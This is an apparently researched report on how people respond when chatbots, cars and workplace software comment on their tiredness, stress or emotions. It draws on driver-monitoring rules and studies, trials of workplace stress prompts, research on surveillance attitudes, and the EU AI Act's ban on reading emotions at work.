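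A backlash can also look larger than it is. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied the protest that followed OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, an older model, in August 2025. OpenAI restored the model within days. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the protest's hashtag on X over nine days. They came from only 381 accounts, or about four posts each. Many more people may have agreed without posting, but we can't tell that from the number of posts.

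Some of those protesters wanted more emotional attention from a chatbot. One complained that GPT-5, the replacement, was "ignoring user emotions" and "even daring to make demands". In 2025, OpenAI was hearing that its new model paid too little attention to feelings, and by March 2026 it was hearing that a later model presumed too much about them. These complaints may well have come from different people, but the same person could hold both views if she wants a chatbot to respond to the feelings she expresses and not comment on any others.

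Forum posts probably leave out the people the remarks helped most. Someone who went to bed because Claude suggested it has little reason to post about it, and someone who saw a doctor after Claude questioned her beliefs has good reasons to keep that private. Experiments avoid this bias because the researchers choose whom to ask. In the study of direct, polite and hesitant chatbots, even the direct style caused only mild anger. This suggests that the angriest posts are unrepresentative, although the study did not test remarks about feelings.

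OpenAI and Anthropic are in a much better position to measure the reaction. They could take a random sample of conversations, find unprompted remarks about the user's state, and count how often the user's next message objects, thanks the model or ignores the remark. They could also withhold such remarks from a random half of the users who would otherwise have received them, then compare how many in each group return the following week. Return visits alone would be a poor measure of success, because a user who logs off to follow good advice to sleep would look the same that night as one who had stopped using the chatbot.

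## Do drivers heed a car that says they are tired or upset?

Most drivers tolerate a warning that they are tired, but many keep driving. A car has better evidence for such a warning than a chatbot has for its bedtime advice, because tiredness shows in a driver's eyelids and steering. Drivers also have an obvious interest in heeding the warning, but stopping takes time.

### How a car detects a tired driver

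Volvo put the first fatigue-monitoring system in a production car, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. It used a forward-facing camera to track changes in the car's position in its lane. Many later systems rely mainly on steering, often combined with journey length and time of day, so a clumsy correction can count for more at 3 a.m. on a motorway than just after breakfast.

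Newer systems point a camera at the driver's face. Infrared light lets the camera work in the dark and through most sunglasses, and software measures how far the eyelids are open in each frame. From this it can calculate PERCLOS, the percentage of time the eyes are closed or nearly closed. A driver whose eyes are closed for a total of nine seconds in a minute has a PERCLOS of 15%. Several experiments listed in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness* found that PERCLOS rose as people went without sleep. Another experiment, with ten adults who stayed awake for up to 28 hours, found no change.

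The camera can also use the angle of the driver's head and eyes to estimate where she is looking. A long look away from the road suggests distraction, and slow or long eye closures suggest sleepiness.

When a measurement crosses a threshold, the car warns the driver. Subaru's DriverFocus, for example, starts with a single beep and the message "take a break". If the driver's eyes are closed for longer or more often, it beeps five times and displays "stay alert". At the highest warning level, it keeps beeping until the camera detects open eyes.

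### What European rules require in 2026

Almost all new cars in the European Union must now have a drowsiness warning, but the European Commission set a low minimum detection rate because it considered the technology immature. In the standard test, volunteers drive until they become sleepy, rating their sleepiness about every five minutes. A system can pass by detecting more than 40% of drowsy episodes on average, or 35% if the test is on an open road. The test has no limit on false alarms, although the rules require manufacturers to minimise errors.

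A car can therefore meet the legal standard while missing more than half of drowsy episodes, so the lack of a warning is little assurance that the driver is alert. An executive quoted in AutoVision News' *University of Iowa Research Sheds Light on Drowsy Driving* said one system passed in a public demonstration in 2023 after detecting 55% of drowsy episodes. His company, Optalert, sells a rival technology, so he has a reason to stress the failures, but 55% is well above the legal minimum.

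Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans must also warn distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Under the Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), a car travelling at 50 km/h or more must warn a driver who has looked down, for instance at a phone in her lap, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The system may use a camera but may not identify the driver. Depending on the model, she can switch off the warnings or the whole system, but either comes back on the next time she starts the car.

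The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver* calls the camera the most contentious part of the new rules. A distraction warning, such as one for looking at a phone, is not quite a comment on how the driver feels. But a manufacturer can use the same gaze-tracking camera to watch for drooping eyelids.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars out of five stars, goes further than the law. Drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points under its old scheme and are worth up to 25 from 2026, according to Auto Express. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives 15 of those points for detecting distraction, including glances in which only the eyes move. The other ten are for states that a driver can't reverse just by looking up. Two points are for impairment from causes such as alcohol or drugs, and the other eight are for the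 states below.

| State | How the system recognises it | Points for warning | Points for intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | Above 7 on the sleepiness scale, or equivalent | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1–2 seconds | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning | None | 2 |

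Three-quarters of the points for drowsiness thus reward what the car does without the driver's cooperation. Once the car classes the driver as drowsy, its collision warning or automatic braking must act at least 0.2 seconds earlier than usual, or about five and a half metres sooner at 100 km/h. The driver must not be able to cancel this adjustment. If she becomes unresponsive, the car must bring itself to a safe stop or slow to a crawl. A manufacturer that follows these incentives will build a car that is safer even if the driver ignores all its warnings.

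Euro NCAP also requires the system to be on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to switch it off with one quick push of a button. Neither the ratings nor the two European regulations require a car to detect anger or sadness.

### Do drivers stop?

The most direct evidence comes from a simulator study at the University of Iowa. John Gaspar's team had 72 men aged 20 to 30 drive along a monotonous highway for about three and a half hours, starting at 2 a.m. after at least 18 hours awake. When software that tracked steering and eye movements classed some of them as very drowsy, a coffee cup appeared on the dashboard, and a sound and a text message told them to take a break. AutoVision News reports that the warnings did not change how often or when drivers took breaks.

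The researchers had told participants that they would earn a bonus for arriving within four hours, but no money unless they finished safely. These incentives may have made people less willing to stop than they would be on a family trip. But real drivers also have reasons to keep driving, and someone with a ferry to catch may have a stronger reason than a volunteer in a simulator.

Drivers who keep going often know that they are tired. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsiness and Decision Making During Long Drives*, which used the same simulator, found that when participants rated themselves extremely drowsy and had a chance to take a break, more than 75% drove on. Objective measures of their drowsiness were only weakly related to whether they stopped. This helps explain why the coffee cup achieved so little. A remark can inform a driver who hasn't noticed that she is tired, but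 it adds little if she already knows and has decided to continue.

A warning can still help drivers who don't stop. In an earlier experiment by Gaspar's team, which used 45-minute simulated drives, 48 drivers received one of six kinds of drowsiness warning and 24 received none. Those who received warnings drifted out of their lane less often while drowsy. On the longer drives, neither drowsiness warnings nor lane-departure alarms improved performance on their own, but drivers given both stayed in their lane better and kept their eyes open more. The combination may work because the lane alarm sounds when the driver most needs to wake up, though it doesn't reduce the driver's need for sleep.

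A break does not fully cure tiredness either. The University of Iowa (2025) reports that breaks improved people's driving for a limited time, and for longer if they had caffeine. Drivers who have taken such breaks before may reasonably doubt that ten minutes at a service station will be enough, but that is a reason to find somewhere to sleep rather than skip the break.

### What owners think of the warnings

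Owners' opinions are more favourable than drivers' behaviour in the simulator might suggest. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) reports a survey of 3,475 US owners by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. About 87% had the system on every time or most times they drove, and 70% wanted it in their next vehicle. Only 4% of those with a driver profile had turned the system off in their settings.

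Most of this goodwill is towards distraction alerts, though. In the previous 30 days, 97% of the system's users had received a distraction alert, but only 37% had received a drowsiness alert. Of that 37%, four in five had at some point received a drowsiness alert when they did not feel drowsy, and 12% had received one when they were about to fall asleep.

Most of these drivers had disagreed with their car about their own state, yet few had turned the system off. Four in five is the share of drivers who reported ever getting a false warning, not the share of warnings that were false. A driver with nine correct warnings and one wrong one would still be counted. Some drivers may also have been drowsier than they felt.

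About 60% of drivers who received the first drowsiness warning also received the stronger one in the same month. Some presumably ignored the first and grew sleepier. Others may have received the two warnings on different trips, or been looking for somewhere to stop when the second came, so the figure is only weak evidence of how often drivers keep driving after a warning.

Among the 133 people who explained why they had turned the system off, 41% said it gave too many alerts and 40% called it annoying. Only 8% mentioned privacy. Even among those who usually left it on, 41% agreed that the alerts were annoying. People apparently accept some irritation from a system they think protects them, as 64% of users agreed that it encouraged them to drive better.

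Subaru emailed invitations to 200,000 owners, and 1.7% completed the survey. Nearly 70% of respondents were over 60. People that age drive drowsy less often than younger people, so they get fewer warnings that might annoy them. The respondents had also bought their cars themselves, and nobody else was receiving the results.

### When the employer knows too

Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) studied a workplace where someone other than the driver received the alerts. They analysed records from 342 trucks at an Australian freight company, which covered almost 80 million kilometres between 2011 and 2015. A dashboard camera detected closed eyes. After each detection, a trained analyst at the manufacturer's operations centre checked a three-second video and confirmed a fatigue event only if the driver's eyes had been closed for at least 1.5 seconds. The truck travelled about 30 metres during an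 average event.

At first the cameras recorded silently. Then the company introduced alarms. Each detection set off a tone or a voice saying "fatigue detected" and made the seat vibrate for four seconds. In the final period, the operations centre also notified the company's dispatchers of every confirmed event, who could speak to the driver, recommend a break or send someone to take over.

| | Silent recording | Alarm in the cab | Alarm and report to the company |
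|---|---|---|---|
| Trips with a fatigue event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Fall from the silent period, adjusted for hours driven | – | 66% | 94% |

Adding the report to the company cut events by 83% compared with the alarm alone. Because the fleet grew between periods, Fitzharris and colleagues also compared only the 16 trucks present from the start. The reductions were slightly larger, at 69% and 97%.

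The trial doesn't establish the simplest interpretation, that the alarm prevented two-thirds of the events and the employer's knowledge prevented most of the rest, because the company introduced the stages one after another instead of assigning them to drivers at random. The company had also begun teaching drivers about fatigue and health at about the time the silent recording started. If those lessons took a while to work, some of their benefit would look like an effect of the alarm.

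Another puzzle is that the share of trips with any fatigue event fell by about two-thirds. The alarm can respond to an event only after the driver's eyes have closed, so if it only woke her, it could prevent the second event of a trip but not the first. Perhaps drivers slept more or stopped earlier to avoid setting off the alarm. False alarms could also have kept some of them awake, since the cab alarm sounded before an analyst had checked the video. Or something else at the company may have changed.

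The extra effect of telling the employer is just as hard to interpret. A driver may rest more because he dreads a call from his boss, but the call can also wake him up, or a replacement driver can take over. Managers could also use the reports to plan better shifts. The researchers had no record of what the company did after each report, so the 83% combines the effects of surveillance and practical help.

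A drop in recorded events also doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in tired drivers. Some sunglasses block the infrared light that the camera uses, and the system discards frames in which it can't track the eyelids. Fitzharris and colleagues adjusted for hours and distance driven, but not for how long the camera had a clear view, so a driver who wore such sunglasses to avoid a report would have appeared less tired. The manufacturer, Seeing Machines, funded the study, employed one of its authors and checked the videos. The researchers argue that bias was minimal because customers could view all the footage and the manufacturer risked legal liability if it missed events.

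These doubts affect the exact percentages more than the general conclusion. A fall from 56 events per 1,000 hours to about one is too large for sunglasses to explain easily, and an earlier study of the same technology in South Africa found a fall of 93%. Someone who can change a driver's schedule can probably do far more about tiredness than a chime can. A private car has no dispatcher, though, and the European rules normally keep the result inside the vehicle.

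### Why truck drivers resist

The Australian trial tracked drivers' eyelids but did not record their opinions. Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, spent years talking to American truckers and others in the industry about electronic monitoring. Her book *Data Driven* (2022) concentrates on the devices that log driving time to enforce legal limits on working hours. Most long-distance trucks in the United States have had to carry these devices since December 2017. They do not detect tiredness. Enforcement rests on the assumption that a driver within the limits is fit to drive and that one who has exceeded them is not.

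Truckers told regulators and Levy that they could judge how tired they were better than a computer could. Limits on driving hours can make a driver stop when he is wide awake, or leave him with hours that his company expects him to use after he has slept badly. The monitoring was supposed to protect drivers from exhaustion, but Levy describes messages in which a company kept pressing a driver to get moving while he was trying to sleep, because its records showed that he could legally drive.

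Levy's main objection is that monitoring does not address the causes of fatigue. Many truckers are paid by the mile and receive little or nothing for hours spent waiting at a warehouse, which gives them a strong reason to keep driving when they are tired. Some tampered with the devices or blocked their signals. In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found that drivers broke the limits on hours less often after the devices became compulsory. But the number of crashes did not fall, and unsafe driving such as speeding increased, perhaps because drivers were trying to cover the same distance in less time.

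In *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras*, the American Transportation Research Institute (2023) asked truckers who already worked with such cameras how much they approved of them. Their average rating was about 2.2 out of 10, in sharp contrast to the response of the Subaru owners, who have similar technology pointed at their faces. But truckers' cameras may send video of them to their employers, and truckers often sleep and eat in the same cab and usually didn't choose to install the camera.

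Delivery drivers have made similar complaints. Gurley (2021), in *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make*, reported that cameras in Amazon's delivery vans marked drivers down when another car cut in front of them or when they checked a side mirror. These errors were more serious than a needless beep in a Subaru, because drivers could lose bonus money and then have to argue with a manager to get it back.

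These workers objected to who received the reading and how it might harm them, at least as much as to the reading itself. Their complaints are therefore weak evidence of how they would react to a private alarm that told them they were tired. The complaints also come from people with a grievance, and a trucker who once woke in time because of an alarm may feel differently.

### When the car responds to a driver's mood

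Anger and sadness can also make people drive badly, so researchers have tried to build cars that respond to these emotions. In *Improving Automotive Safety by Pairing Driver Emotion and Car Voice Emotion*, Nass, Jonsson and colleagues (2005) used videos to make 40 people happy or upset, then had them drive in a simulator. While they drove, a recorded voice made conversation in an energetic or subdued tone. Happy drivers who heard the energetic voice and upset drivers who heard the subdued one had fewer accidents, paid more attention to the road and talked more to the car than those who heard a mismatched voice.

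The voice never told drivers that they seemed upset. The car did not have to detect their moods because the experimenters had created them and knew roughly how each driver felt. The result suggests that a car can adapt to a driver's mood without mentioning it, which would avoid an argument about whether the car is right. However, a car that misread an upset driver as happy would choose the energetic voice, and in this experiment that combination made driving worse. Drivers would also find it harder to notice and correct a misreading that the car did not say aloud.

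Braun, Schubert and colleagues (2019) tested more open responses in *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies*. They induced anger in 30 people and sadness in another 30, then compared four approaches in a driving simulator: coloured ambient light, a visual notification, an ordinary voice assistant and an assistant that expressed empathy. The empathic assistant improved people's negative moods the most and received the best ratings, but some participants resented the prospect of a paternalistic car.

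These results suggest that drivers don't always object to a car mentioning their feelings. Participants preferred the assistant that acknowledged emotions to the one that did not, much as people in the experiment on workplace anger preferred a chatbot that validated their feelings. But the researchers had deliberately upset these drivers, so an assistant that mentioned their mood would usually have been right. Anger is rarer on an ordinary commute, so the car would more often sympathise with someone who was only concentrating. Participants also used the assistant in a laboratory, so the results don't show whether they would still like it after a year of daily use in their own car.

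### Is "tired" easier to accept than "angry"?

Drivers probably accept being told that they are tired more readily than being told that they are angry. Tiredness is easier for a driver to check and implies less blame. "You seem angry" may sound like a criticism of how the driver treats other people. If another driver has just cut her off, she may think her anger is justified and the car is taking the wrong side.

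The evidence for this comparison is weak. Thousands of mostly older people had lived with a drowsiness system in a car they chose, while 60 people spent a short time in a simulator with an assistant that responded to their mood. The messages also differed. Subaru's system beeps and says "take a break", while the assistant offered sympathy, so the wording could easily matter more than whether the message was about tiredness or mood. None of these studies had the same car tell some drivers they were tired and others they were angry.

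The truckers objected fiercely to machines that judged their fitness to drive, although drivers are supposed to accept comments about fatigue more easily than comments about emotion. They may well prefer a private remark about anger to a remark about tiredness that also goes to their boss. In Europe, the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work would generally stop an employer from offering them a system that comments on anger, even privately.

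Drivers can also accept a remark without acting on it, and they may be more likely to act on one about anger than one about tiredness. A tired driver has to stop, perhaps for the night, and most people in the simulator would not even take a short break. An angry driver can put on some music or leave a larger gap to the car in front and still arrive on time, so they might slow down even if they resent being told they seem angry.

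## How do employees respond when software at work comments on their stress?

Office workers do more stress-relief exercises when software prompts them at stressful moments, but there is little evidence that this timing reduces their stress. How they feel about the software depends a great deal on who else can see its readings. For example, an employee may be happy to keep a private chart of her moods at work but refuse to keep one if her manager gets a copy.

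### How software chooses the moment

A just-in-time prompt is a suggestion that software makes when a worker's stress reading crosses a threshold, rather than at a fixed hour. The threshold should reflect the worker's own normal range, because a pulse high for one person may be normal for another. Designers can also set rules for interruptions, such as Cisco's limit on how often it offers a break.

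Tong et al. (2023) built a browser plugin that suggests short exercises based on techniques such as mindfulness meditation and cognitive behavioural therapy. It selects from more than 160 exercises using the worker's traits and preferences, what she is doing, and which exercises have helped her before.

Software that prompts workers when their stress readings peak may well interrupt them when they are busiest and least able to stop. *Under Pressure* (2025), a study of office workers, warns that prompts can add to the mental load they are supposed to reduce. It also suggests that stress continues to impair people long after the event that caused it. A prompt sent after a difficult meeting could therefore still be useful, although lingering stress may also make the worker less responsive to it.

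### Do the prompts reduce stress?

Howe, Morshed and colleagues (2022), in *Design of Digital Workplace Stress-Reduction Intervention Systems*, tested the timing of prompts with 86 people over four weeks. Some participants scheduled their stress-relief exercises in advance, while others received a prompt when the system estimated that they were stressed. Those with stress-triggered prompts completed significantly more exercises, but the reduction in stress did not differ significantly between the two groups, either just after an exercise or over the whole study.

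One possible reason is that participants gave the highest ratings to exercises that took little effort, but the ones that took more effort reduced stress the most. A company that judged its wellness software by user ratings could easily end up promoting the less effective exercises.

With 86 people divided between two schedules, the study could have missed a modest benefit from timing. The higher uptake also doesn't show that the system was good at detecting stress, because no group received prompts at random times. Participants said that the stress-triggered prompts made them feel accountable, but randomly timed prompts might have done that just as well. They also wanted some control over when prompts appeared, which suggests that even people who find prompts useful don't want to leave the timing entirely to software.

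A better test would randomise whether the software prompts a worker each time her reading crosses the threshold. Researchers would then compare her stress an hour later with and without a prompt. If 86 people each crossed the threshold three times a day for 20 working days, there would be 5,160 occasions to compare.

Larger trials of workplace apps mostly don't test how well software times its suggestions. HCPLive (2025) describes a randomised trial that recruited 1,458 adults and compared a digital meditation programme with a waiting list. Such a trial can show whether meditation relieves stress at work, but not whether software can pick a good moment to suggest it, because the programme did not depend on a stress reading.

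Even a well-timed exercise does not remove the cause of the stress. *Under Pressure* recommends that employers also change the workplace, such as its noise, lighting and partitions. It adds that stress is not always negative. Someone absorbed in work she enjoys on a tight deadline may have a high stress reading, and for her the prompt is just an interruption.

### What the camera saw and what workers felt

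A system can't time its prompts well if its readings are wrong, and face-reading software did badly in an ordinary office. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, recorded 15 people at a large technology company for one working day. A webcam program estimated how strongly each face showed anger, contempt, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise, and classed the rest as neutral. Participants noted how they felt in a diary about every half hour. The researchers then reduced both records to positive, negative or neutral and compared them at the 215 moments for which they had both.

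The strongest emotion the software detected matched the diary 35.4% of the time, barely better than the 33% or so expected from guessing at random among three options. This was partly because people show little emotion to a computer screen. For 11 of the 15 participants, "neutral" was the strongest label all day.

The often-quoted figure of nearly 60% (58.6%) is the best match Kaur and colleagues got after several adjustments. They looked for moments when an emotion rose above a person's usual level, and ignored any emotion the software detected almost all day. They also counted negative and neutral expressions as positive when someone was typing or clicking a lot and leaning towards the screen, because the software tended to mistake concentration for a bad mood. But they tested these adjustments on the same people whose data they had used to devise them, so the software would probably do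 worse in a new office.

Participants could explain some of the errors. One participant was short and sat far from the screen, so they were always looking up at it, and the software classified their expression as anger. It classified another participant's yawns as surprise. A third suspected that the software kept detecting contempt because they glanced sideways whenever somebody walked past the office.

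However, when participants saw charts of their day, they judged 183 of the 215 readings (85%) to be accurate. As with the E-meter, people seem to have been convinced by readings that bore little relation to how they felt, but there are more innocent explanations. The charts also showed mouse and keyboard activity, which the software recorded well, and participants had expected very little of the software. They may also have been judging whether it had described their faces correctly, since a person can look angry without feeling angry.

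Newer AI has the same difficulty. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which can describe images in words, on people working with a robot. The model's descriptions of their emotions had an average similarity of 0.860 to those of human observers, but only 0.693 to people's own reports. The two figures come from separate studies, and people reported their feelings after the task, when they might have misremembered them. Still, the gap makes sense because the model and the observers could see only how someone looked. Better software may therefore detect a frown as reliably as a colleague does and still misidentify the feeling behind it.

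Despite the errors, most of Kaur and colleagues' participants could see themselves using such a tool to track their own moods, but they did not want their employer to have the data. One said, "I like seeing these visualizations, but I don't like the opportunity for surveillance". The participants were mostly researchers and developers who had volunteered to have a camera watch them, so other employees may be less enthusiastic.

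### When only a machine is watching

If workers mainly fear what other people will think of them, they should prefer a system in which no person sees the data. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports this preference in five experiments with 3,499 participants in total.

In one experiment, 117 university students took a test while an app tracked them, and about 79% chose to have the app run by an algorithm rather than a human analyst. In another, 215 MBA students considered two job offers. Both companies required a badge that tracked employees' social interactions, controlled by an algorithm at one company and by a person at the other. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students' likelihood of accepting the job averaged 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the person. They expected to feel freer with the algorithm and to worry less about what others thought of them.

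In another experiment, 1,003 US adults imagined working in an airline's call centre that offered an optional smartwatch programme. Some read that the watch would track their work to help them earn bigger bonuses, and others that it would track behaviour unrelated to work to improve their health. Willingness to use the watch averaged 3.81 when an algorithm analysed the data and 3.30 when a person did. Whether the programme concerned work or health made no significant difference.

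People preferred being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a person, but they weren't keen on it. In both the badge and smartwatch experiments, the average ratings for the algorithm were below 4, the midpoint of all these scales. In another experiment, 82% of the people who imagined working at a company with no monitoring liked the situation, compared with 47% when an algorithm tracked them and about 41% when a person did.

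In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They first asked 107 people to recall one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. Participants remembered feeling less autonomy under the AI (2.81 out of 7, compared with 3.32 under a person) and a stronger desire to resist. These were real experiences, but the occasions may have differed in other ways.

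The researchers then monitored people directly. Participants met in small groups on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park. They believed either a research assistant or an AI was watching, although the "AI Technology Feed" in the meeting was only a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group heard that it was not producing enough ideas. Each person then worked alone to think up attractions for the park.

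In the first version of this experiment, with 157 students, those who thought an AI was watching came up with an average of 6.07 ideas, compared with 8.37 for those watched by the assistant. About 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring in their feedback on the study, compared with 7% of the other group. But the assistant had left the room during the task and delivered the message aloud, while the AI account stayed and sent text. In a second version with 117 people, which removed these differences, the gaps were smaller but in the same direction. Participants came up with 6.18 ideas under the AI and 7.74 under the assistant. They also felt less autonomy under the AI (3.91 compared with 4.61).

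Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do. Someone who stops typing to think may trust a person to understand the pause, but fear that software will count it as idleness. One participant complained that the AI monitor "went off" when people were just trying to think. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, similarly argue that loss of context matters to how online workers respond to surveillance. But loss of context may not explain everything. In the second Zoom experiment, lower autonomy was linked to more criticism but not to fewer ideas, so participants may have found the AI distracting or unpleasant.

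### Does the purpose explain the disagreement?

The two papers would be consistent if people welcome a machine that helps them and resist one that evaluates them. Each paper includes an experiment that tests this. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in telephone sales, where either an algorithm or a person would analyse some of their calls. Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed adults to imagine managing a training team while wearing a badge that tracked their social interactions. Both experiments also varied what the employer would do with the results.

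| Average rating (1 to 7, higher is more favourable) | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Felt autonomy, calls analysed for evaluation (Schlund and Zitek) | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Felt autonomy, calls analysed for feedback (Schlund and Zitek) | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Acceptance of badge, data used for company decisions (Raveendhran and Fast) | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Acceptance of badge, data used only for feedback (Raveendhran and Fast) | 3.28 | 2.81 |

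The purpose of the analysis only partly explains why the papers' findings differ. In the sales experiment, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm when it evaluated them, but not when it only gave feedback. But people preferred an algorithm to a human for analysing the badge data even when the company would use the data for decisions about staff, and the algorithm's advantage did not depend significantly on the purpose.

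The different measures in the table don't explain the conflict either. Raveendhran and Fast also measured autonomy in the experiment with the MBA students, who felt more autonomous with the algorithm.

What a human reviewer adds may explain the results better. In the badge experiments, a device tracks the worker all day whoever analyses the data, and a human analyst also learns whom she talks to and how. In the sales experiment, the human reviews a few calls, as supervisors have long done, and the algorithm takes over that job. People may dislike both having an extra person look at intimate data and losing a person who might have understood them. Neither paper tested this explanation, but an experiment could do so by having either a person or an algorithm review either a few calls or a day of badge data.

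If the explanation is right, workers should prefer that no person see a stress reading from their watch, since it is at least as intimate as a record of their conversations. But they might still want a person to make any decision based on it, such as whether to reduce someone's workload.

The papers agree that people respond better to feedback than to evaluation. In the sales experiment, changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to feedback raised people's sense of autonomy by 0.69 points, almost twice the 0.36-point gap between being evaluated by the algorithm and by a person. The change also lowered their intention to quit from 5.20 to 4.34.

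An employer gets this benefit only if workers believe the monitoring is supportive. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a company promises feedback and then uses the data for evaluation. Cisco's customers face a similar problem because supervisors can see each worker's break count.

No participant in these experiments was told that they seemed stressed, and in most of the experiments people imagined a job rather than doing one. Schlund and Zitek note that they ran theirs before the public could use chatbots such as ChatGPT. People who now talk to AI every day may trust it more to understand context, or may have seen more of its mistakes.

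### Performing for the sensor

Many jobs require people to display feelings they don't have. A waiter smiles at a rude customer, and a nurse stays calm in front of a frightened patient. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in 1983. Software that monitors emotion can make it harder, because the worker then has to display the required feelings to the software as well as to the customer.

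In *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers about such software. Six knew their employer used it, and the other nine imagined it in their own workplace. A customer service worker said that when the software monitoring her calls flagged her as not perky enough, she would "get a whisper" along the lines of "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!"

The whisper is a remark about a worker's emotions, but it is meant to make her sound better, mainly for the customer's benefit, while a break gives her time to feel better. After an abusive call, one system might respond to an accurate reading of her mood by giving her a minute's rest, and another by prompting her to sound more cheerful.

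Workers also changed how they looked and sounded to keep their feelings private. One teacher's employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons. It used the readings to coach teachers, telling them that they were not expressing themselves "the right way" and might not be rehired. When she disagreed with an automated lesson plan, she worried that her expression would show it, so she controlled her face and lowered her voice to keep the software from detecting that she was upset.

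Such performances tire workers and make the readings less useful. If everyone learns to look calm, a manager may see the stress scores fall and conclude that morale has improved. The problem also occurs outside offices. Schlund and Zitek quote a student who wanted to keep exam-monitoring software from falsely flagging them for cheating and said, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now".

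Some workers found the monitoring itself stressful. The customer service worker called it draining, and a call-centre worker whose employer analysed webcam recordings described a constant sense of worry. A social worker who had not experienced such software thought it hypocritical for employers to push staff for profit and then make them responsible for their own wellbeing. A stress monitor could therefore add to the stress it measures, although interviews can't show by how much.

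Open refusal was risky. The call-centre worker said that employees had to sign a consent form for the cameras to keep their jobs, and that a colleague who did not sign had to leave. Those who stayed complained to each other only in person, so the company would have no record. An employer that counted formal objections would have found few and might have concluded that its staff were content. In another workplace, employees responded to the software by asking why the organisation did not trust them.

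Even an accurate reading can harm the worker. A healthcare aide told the researchers about a pregnant colleague whose software readings showed negative emotions. When her employer raised this, the colleague felt forced to reveal the pregnancy to explain the readings. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she left. This account is second-hand, and the employer might describe it differently. But if it is right, the software read her emotions correctly, and more accurate software would not have helped her.

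Fifteen interviews can reveal possible effects but are too few to show how common they are. Most of the six workers with direct experience of the software were in jobs that already demanded emotional labour, and the researchers relied on workers' own accounts of what the software did. A larger study by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) analysed written answers from 395 US adults, who saw some possible benefits to their wellbeing but more risks. Some expected to conform by performing the right emotions, while others expected to refuse, even if that meant quitting.

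Workers are open to some uses of the technology. A team leader at a factory thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents around dangerous machinery, but she feared the software would misread her, because people often thought she looked upset when she was happy. In *Sensible and Sensitive AI for Worker Wellbeing*, Das Swain and colleagues (2024) asked workers to judge descriptions of different monitoring systems. Workers preferred systems that gave insights into their mental wellbeing to ones that measured their performance, but resisted any that automatically sent those insights to someone else.

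That is close to what Kaur and colleagues' participants wanted, but it is hard for an employer to provide. Suh, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), half of them at Microsoft, describe conflicts over who owns the data, who holds power, and what "wellbeing" means. An employer might call a worker well if she finishes her shift without mistakes, while she might want enough energy left to cook dinner.

### Europe's ban on reading emotions at work

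The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that patent records show many large technology companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, are interested in workers' emotions. A patent doesn't mean that a company will sell the product, and in the European Union it often could not.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems but left this ban in place.

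Consent is not one of the exceptions. This protects people like the call-centre worker who signed because he needed the job, but it may also stop an employer from offering a tool that its staff would like. A private chart of a worker's moods might be allowed for reasons similar to those that allow emotion recognition for personal training, but the case is less clear.

The safety exception also does not cover general stress or burnout, so it would not permit most office wellness prompts that rely on biometric data.

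The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so the factory team leader's employer could warn her that she was tired without needing the safety exception. This gives companies a reason to prefer the word "tired" to "stressed". But relabelling a stress score as a fatigue score should not be enough, because the Act's rules depend on what the system infers.

A similar argument could arise over the whisper about smiling. Under the Act, detecting an obvious expression such as a smile is not emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, so a company might claim that its software only checks for smiles. That defense would be hard to make for a system that tells a worker she does not sound cheerful enough.

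The Act's ban is limited to emotion readings based on biometric data, but workers in these studies cared more about who received the readings. The ban can therefore cover voice analysis that only the worker sees, but not software that infers her emotions from transcripts and reports them to her supervisor. Data protection and employment law still apply to that software.

The American workers had no such ban to rely on. In 2023, Roemmich and colleagues described the use of emotion AI in workplaces as largely unregulated. But Congress had restricted a related technology in 1988, when it barred most private employers from using lie detectors, which had become common at work.

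## What does clinicians' alert fatigue show about repeated warnings?

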